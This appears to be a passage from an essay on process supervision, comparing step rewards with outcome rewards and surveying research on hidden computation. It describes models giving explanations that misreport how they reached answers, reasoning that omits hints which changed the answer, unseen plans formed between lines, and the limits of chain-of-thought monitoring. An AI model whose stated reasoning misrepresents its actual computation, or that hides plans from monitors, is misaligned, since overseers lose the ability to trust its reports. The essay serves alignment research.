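Designers want a step reward that distinguishes between successful methods but never favours a less successful one. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition for the second part. They study models that act, read the result and act again. At each point $h$, let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the actions that can still lead to the highest average outcome reward, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{proc}}(h)$ the actions that can still lead to the highest average total of process rewards. A policy that maximises the process reward always maximises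 the outcome reward too if and only if

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{proc}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every } h$$

Potential-based shaping makes the two sets equal, which satisfies the condition and preserves every tie. But the condition also allows the first set to be smaller. If the outcome reward accepts both the sentence about days and a true sentence, a process reward can accept only the true one without losing accuracy, as Premise 4 requires.

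A small bonus for approved working can separate methods that tie on outcome reward. Suppose two methods tie at 0.90 and every other method earns at most 0.88. Wu and colleagues show that process values can't promote a worse option if they differ from the outcome values by less than half the gap between the best and next-best options, which here means less than 0.01. A bonus of 0.005 would therefore separate the two leaders and keep both ahead of the rest. A bonus this small can't correct a misspecified outcome reward. If the intended method earns 0.70 and the unwanted one 0.85, the bonus has to exceed 0.15 to reverse their order, which violates the condition.

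Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a task in which a model pays to use tools that give uncertain evidence, then guesses a hidden answer. Models rewarded for the outcome behaved most like a planner that considers all the remaining choices, while models rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. They then counted more of the later progress in each action's reward by raising a discount factor from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). The learned behaviour switched from the one-step rule to the planner between 0.5 and 0.7, and the last violations of the condition in their test cases disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95.

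At a discount of 1, the expected process reward equalled the expected outcome reward apart from a constant, so it could not lower accuracy or break ties between methods with the same expected outcome reward. The experiments used small artificial tasks with hand-written scoring rules. They tested whether process rewards harm the outcome, but not whether they select the better of two methods that earn the same outcome reward.

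Some methods improve accuracy with step scores without using them to compare attempts that all succeed. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) modify GRPO, which learns nothing from the rewards when every attempt at a problem earns the same reward. They use a process reward model only when all the attempts fail. If some succeed, they use only the outcome reward, and if all succeed, they leave the step scores off because they consider the problem solved. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

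They had good reason to be cautious, since the process reward model gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder problems. They also report better reasoning, perhaps because sound habits learned on failed problems carry over to others. But a lucky guess and a sound solution to the same problem get the same reward if both succeed.

### What independent judgments cost

Premise 4 therefore needs judgments of steps that can differ even when the outcomes are the same. The judge can be trained on outcomes, as long as it judges a step by reading it and not by counting the successes that follow. TIPS rewarded judges only for their verdicts on answers, but they could still mark a step invalid in a solution with the right answer.

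Such judgments are expensive, and *R-PRM* (2025) describes step-level data as extremely scarce and costly to annotate. Generating eight continuations for each of a million steps means producing eight million partial solutions, which requires a lot of computing but doesn't require mathematicians.

Developers can label fewer solutions by concentrating on those with right answers, which were only 14% of PRM800K, since the outcome reward already penalises wrong answers. They might also ask for one grade for the whole working instead of a label for each step. The proof about totals offers some support for using a single grade, although step labels did better than a single verdict in Lightman and colleagues' small experiment.

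The need for expertise is harder to reduce, because raters often disagree about errors in solutions that reach the right answer, even for grade-school problems. A model can replace the human judge, but somebody still has to check that it recognises errors in such solutions. A proof checker such as Lean avoids much of this difficulty, but only for reasoning that someone has translated into formal steps.

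When outcome rewards are tied, a judge doesn't need to be very accurate, but its errors mustn't favour the wrong method. In the earlier example of KL-regularised training, a bonus of 0.1 for approved working raised a ratio of three to one to about 22 to one, assuming a perfect judge. If the judge instead approves 60% of sound solutions and 40% of flawed ones, the average difference in reward is only 0.02 and the ratio rises to about 4.5 to one, still an improvement. If it approves 40% of sound solutions and 60% of flawed ones, because it finds fluent but mistaken working more convincing than correct but awkward working, the ratio falls to two to one. More labels from the same judge would only make the trained scorer better at reproducing that preference.

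## Whether the ambiguity left inside a step is smaller or safer

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and at each step the model has four options, only one of which people would endorse. That gives $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 possible traces. If 5% of them reach the right answer, about 52,000 pass a check of the answer. Now suppose a judge reads every step, always accepts the endorsed option and accepts each bad one with probability 0.1. The judge accepts an average of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 options per step. If the judge's mistakes on different steps are independent, the average number of traces that pass is

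$$1.3^{10} \approx 14$$

This is a good answer to the claim that judging steps leaves as much ambiguity as judging results. About 13 of the 14 traces still contain a bad step, but if 5% of those 13 reach the right answer, also checking the answer leaves fewer than two traces on average.

But counting traces exaggerates the benefit, because a model doesn't write them all equally often. Suppose the starting model picks the endorsed option 70% of the time and each bad option 10% of the time, and training doesn't change the relative frequencies of the traces that pass.

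| Check | Traces that pass, on average | Share of passing attempts with every step sound |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 52,000 | 37% |
| Steps only | 14 | 66% |
| Both | 1.6 | 97% |

Checking steps instead of answers removes more than 99.9% of the traces that would have passed, but it less than doubles the share of sound attempts, because the model rarely produced most of the removed traces. Using both checks works much better than using either alone, at least when the judge's mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

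None of these figures measures hidden computation. If three different computations could produce each line, $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations could produce a single ten-line trace. A perfect judge would pass only the endorsed trace, but any of the 59,049 combinations could still have produced it. The true number could be much smaller, because a real network uses the same weights for every line and the choices aren't independent, but a judge who reads only the text can't reduce it.

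### Different computations behind the same answer

Small networks can learn to do the same task in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. The Clock algorithm turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For 8 and 6, this gives 240° + 180° = 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm works, roughly, from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Here the midpoint is in the direction of 7 o'clock, at 210°, and doubling that angle gives the same 420°. This method works poorly for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The networks often ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

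The networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the researchers varied network width and the strength of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. So a network's design can determine which method it uses even when the task is the same.

Whether these count as different methods depends on how closely we compare them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that both kinds of network carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. Designers probably don't care whether a network uses clocks or pizzas. They are more likely to care whether it calculated an answer or memorized it. Counting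 hidden computations therefore exaggerates the problem if most of them differ only in ways that don't matter.

Researchers have also found a mismatch between method and explanation in a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable approximation of the model from "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features influenced one another. They then tested many of their findings by changing the features inside the real model.

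To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 is carried to the tens. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another hidden method, in which Llama 3.1 8B adds using circular representations of numbers.

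A judge would approve every line of Haiku's explanation, since the arithmetic is correct. The explanation came after the answer, so it doesn't show that reasoning written beforehand is equally inaccurate about the model's method. But Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Process supervision might likewise teach a model to write good explanations without changing how it gets its answers.

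A model can also use two methods for one answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku first identified Texas internally and then found its capital, Austin. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California made the model answer Sacramento, which confirmed that it used this intermediate step. But Haiku also used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. If this is common, a step reward might change how much a model relies on each method without eliminating either.

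These findings show that such mechanisms exist but don't establish how common they are. The technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Reasoning written before an answer has more opportunity to influence it. To test whether the reasoning reports what actually influenced the answer, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint. For example, if the hint makes the model switch on 30 out of 100 questions, and the reasoning mentions the hint on six of those 30, the faithfulness rate is 20%.

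Measured rates have been low. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found rates as low as 25% for some types of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. Both papers are probably summarising the same study using different measures, so their figures shouldn't count as independent evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more encouraging study, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only one multiple-choice benchmark and one kind of hint, which tested whether the models would go along with an opinion.

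*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains what these tests are looking for with a simple diagram:

$$P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$$

In faithful reasoning, the prompt $P$ affects the answer $A$ only through the written reasoning $C$. This requires that $C$ contains the relevant information, that $C$ helps produce $A$, and that no shortcut runs directly from $P$ to $A$. A reader can check whether $C$ contains the information, but finding a shortcut or showing that $C$ affected $A$ takes an experiment.

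One such experiment puts a mistake into the reasoning. In the face-mask problem, researchers could change "six masks a day" to seven and let the model continue. An answer of 14 would suggest that the model used the written number, while an answer of 12 would suggest that it got the result some other way or noticed the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses this kind of test to find out whether wrong reasoning constrains what follows. Removing steps instead tests whether the model needs the reasoning at all.

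Hint tests show that reasoning can leave out the main cause of an answer without containing any false statement. A judge who marks down only false steps would give that reasoning full marks. But a low rate in a hint test doesn't mean that most of a model's reasoning is false, because the rate covers only cases where a hint changed the answer. The hint also gives the model an unusually easy shortcut, and a problem that needs a long calculation may not offer one like it.

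### How reliable the judges are

The count at the start assumed that judges accept a bad option 10% of the time. Uesato and colleagues screened judges carefully for their grade-school problems. Candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 joined the pool. They later removed the ratings of four more people who often disagreed with the others.

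For the training data, the remaining raters agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.915, far above the 0.34 for solutions with right answers, which is the relevant figure for underdetermination. The 0.915 is slightly too favourable, because the researchers measured agreement on the same solutions they had used to remove unreliable raters. Those solutions also came from problems where the model's most common answer was wrong.

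We can use the disagreement to estimate how often a judge misses a flaw. For the model trained on final answers, each rater found fault with 19.8% of the solutions on average, and both found fault with 7.9%. So when one rater found a flaw, the other did too in about 40% of cases. What this implies depends on why they disagreed:

- If raters never reported a false error and missed real ones independently, each caught only 40% of the flawed solutions, and about half of all the solutions were flawed.
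- If raters never missed a real error and made false reports independently, only about 6% of the solutions were flawed.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, and some of the disagreement may be about what counts as an error. But under the first assumption, a judge passes 60% of flawed solutions. If each of those solutions had one bad step, the judge would accept a bad step with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, and the count would become $(1 + 3 \times 0.6)^{10}$, or about 30,000 traces, not far below the 52,000 that pass an answer check. This estimate is too pessimistic in general, because many bad steps are obvious, but it shows how much of the apparent narrowing depends on the judge.

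A second judge helps if the two make different mistakes. If two independent judges each accept a bad option 10% of the time, both accept it 1% of the time, and the average number of traces that pass falls from 14 to 1.3. If both accept the same bad options, the number stays at 14.

### How long a step should be

Designers could try to make judging easier by shortening the steps. One sum is easier to check than a page of working, but a single line may not show whether the work is going in a useful direction. The invented figures below illustrate the trade-off.

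| Length of step | Wrong calculations caught | Useless directions caught | All mistakes caught, if both kinds are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 line | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| 5 lines | 85% | 60% | 72.5% |
| 20 lines | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Steps of five lines work best here. But if nine in ten mistakes were wrong calculations, single-line steps would work best, with 87.5% of all mistakes caught, compared with 82.5% for five lines and 62% for twenty. So the best step length for grade-school mathematics might be a poor one for research or engineering.

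More steps also mean more chances to reject good work. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a sound solution with ten steps passes 82% of the time, and one with 50 steps passes only 36% of the time. A judge who is accurate enough when solutions are split into a few long steps may therefore reject too many sound solutions when they are split into many short ones.

Uesato and colleagues have a little evidence on this. In early experiments, using a reward model to choose a solution line by line increased the final-answer error by 1 to 2% compared with choosing among complete solutions. In their main results, training one line at a time with a process reward model gave a trace error of 3.8%, while training on complete traces with an outcome reward model gave 3.4%. The raters' disagreement was much larger than that difference, and both models had first been trained to imitate human solutions.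 The smaller units gave no clear advantage, but grade-school solutions may be too short to show much of one.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Rewarding written reasoning can cause the text to diverge from the computation that produces the answer. Developers who want to learn about a model from its reasoning therefore have a reason not to reward that reasoning.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes "initial guidelines" that the company thinks should support an argument that a reinforcement learning run is safe. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of them is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

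OpenAI's earlier training didn't always follow this recommendation. OpenAI disclosed that some graders had been able to see recent models' reasoning during training. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and evaluates during training how well monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions.

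The guideline is in tension with OpenAI's 2023 announcement, which recommended process supervision because it rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. The two are compatible if developers treat a model's private reasoning differently from the work it presents. A mathematics model could reason without being graded, then write out a solution whose steps earn rewards. Students using the model as a tutor would still get sound explanations, and researchers could still study the private reasoning. But the step rewards would then apply only to the presented solution, and the reasoning that led to it would become part of the hidden process that those rewards don't constrain.

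### Less room for a plan, but not for a disposition

The remaining ambiguity may be safer, mainly because short steps leave less room for a plan nobody has seen. A check may also catch a bad plan before the model carries it out. But the MONA paper acknowledges that a model can still do harm within a single step.

Lindsey and colleagues found a small unseen plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" became active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed earlier words in the line as well as the last one. When the researchers added features for a chosen word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan ahead, or their method may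 have missed some plans.

Planning a rhyme is harmless, but the experiment shows that dividing text into lines doesn't divide the hidden computation in the same way. The model formed its plan at the line break, when the text contained no sign of it, and the plan influenced words the model wrote later. In an ordinary language model, attention can carry hidden information from one line to the next even if people approve every line. To prevent this, designers have to separate the components and let only text pass between them, as Ought proposed.

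How much work a model can do without writing it down also depends on the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a written chain of thought improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. The researchers call this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. A step short enough for today's model might therefore leave its successor too much room for unwritten reasoning.

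Short steps do even less about harmful dispositions, because a disposition doesn't need any hidden planning until the right situation arises. Suppose a model behaves well except in a situation that comes up once in every million steps. If people label 800,000 randomly chosen steps, the chance that none of them involves this situation is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{800{,}000} \approx e^{-0.8} \approx 45\%$$

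Splitting each step in two would double the number of labels without adding new situations.

There is little evidence on whether step labels improve behaviour in new situations. Uesato and colleagues tested six of their systems on 633 pre-algebra problems from a different dataset. Each got between 63% and 68% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. The model trained on final answers from a handful of examples had an error rate of 65.7%, compared with 67.6% for the one trained to imitate human solutions. This test measured only answers, so the reasoning might still have differed, but the results give no sign that supervising the written steps taught the model a more general method.

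I expect short steps with good judges to reduce the risk from plans that a model forms and carries out between checks, but not the risk from a disposition that fits every approved step. How much this reduces the total danger depends on how likely such dispositions are, which none of these experiments measures.

### An experiment that could decide between the two views

The experiments above don't compare the internal methods of models trained with step rewards to those of equally successful models trained without them. Researchers could do this using problems with a known shortcut. For example, each training problem could have a code in its heading that always determines the answer. A model could then earn full reward by either calculating the answer or reading the code. To check that both methods earn the same reward, researchers could first teach each one to a separate copy of the model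 and compare the copies' rewards.

They would then start from a model that sometimes uses both methods and train many copies, changing only the random seed within each of three groups:

- One group gets a reward for the right answer.
- Another gets the same reward plus a bonus for steps that judges approve.
- A control group gets the answer reward plus an equally large bonus for something irrelevant, such as tidy layout.

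The control group tests whether any additional reward changes the method. The researchers should compare the copies at the same accuracy, say when each first gets 95% of answers right. Otherwise they might mistake a difference in progress for a difference in method.

Researchers could look for the internal method by adapting the experiment that replaced Texas with California. Suppose a problem requires the model to calculate 6 and then double it. The researchers replace the model's internal representation of 6 with one of 8, and change the written number to match in case the model rereads it. The answer should change from 12 to 16 if the model calculates it, but stay at 12 if the model relies on the code. If the researchers change only the code, the answer should change only if the model relies on the code. Changing the written and internal numbers separately would show whether the model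 uses what it writes.

| Effect of step rewards on the text | Effect on the internal method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sounder steps | More copies calculate | Step rewards help to select the intended method |
| Sounder steps | No change | Step rewards mainly improve the writing |
| Sounder steps | Fewer copies calculate | Step rewards make the shortcut harder to see |

The number of copies matters more than the number of test problems, because testing one copy on a thousand problems still shows only one result of training. If 10 of the 20 copies trained without step rewards calculated, and 16 of the 20 trained with them did, chance could plausibly explain the difference. The same proportions with 40 copies in each group would be fairly convincing.

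The researchers should also test every copy on problems where the code is wrong. If a copy calculates in training but follows the code on unfamiliar problems, then a causal test on familiar problems can miss a disposition. They could then repeat the experiment with a shortcut that takes several steps to prepare, with judges checking every line in some runs and every twenty lines in others. If short steps leave less room for unseen plans, the shortcut should be less common when judges check every line, even when accuracy and the judges' approval rates are the same.
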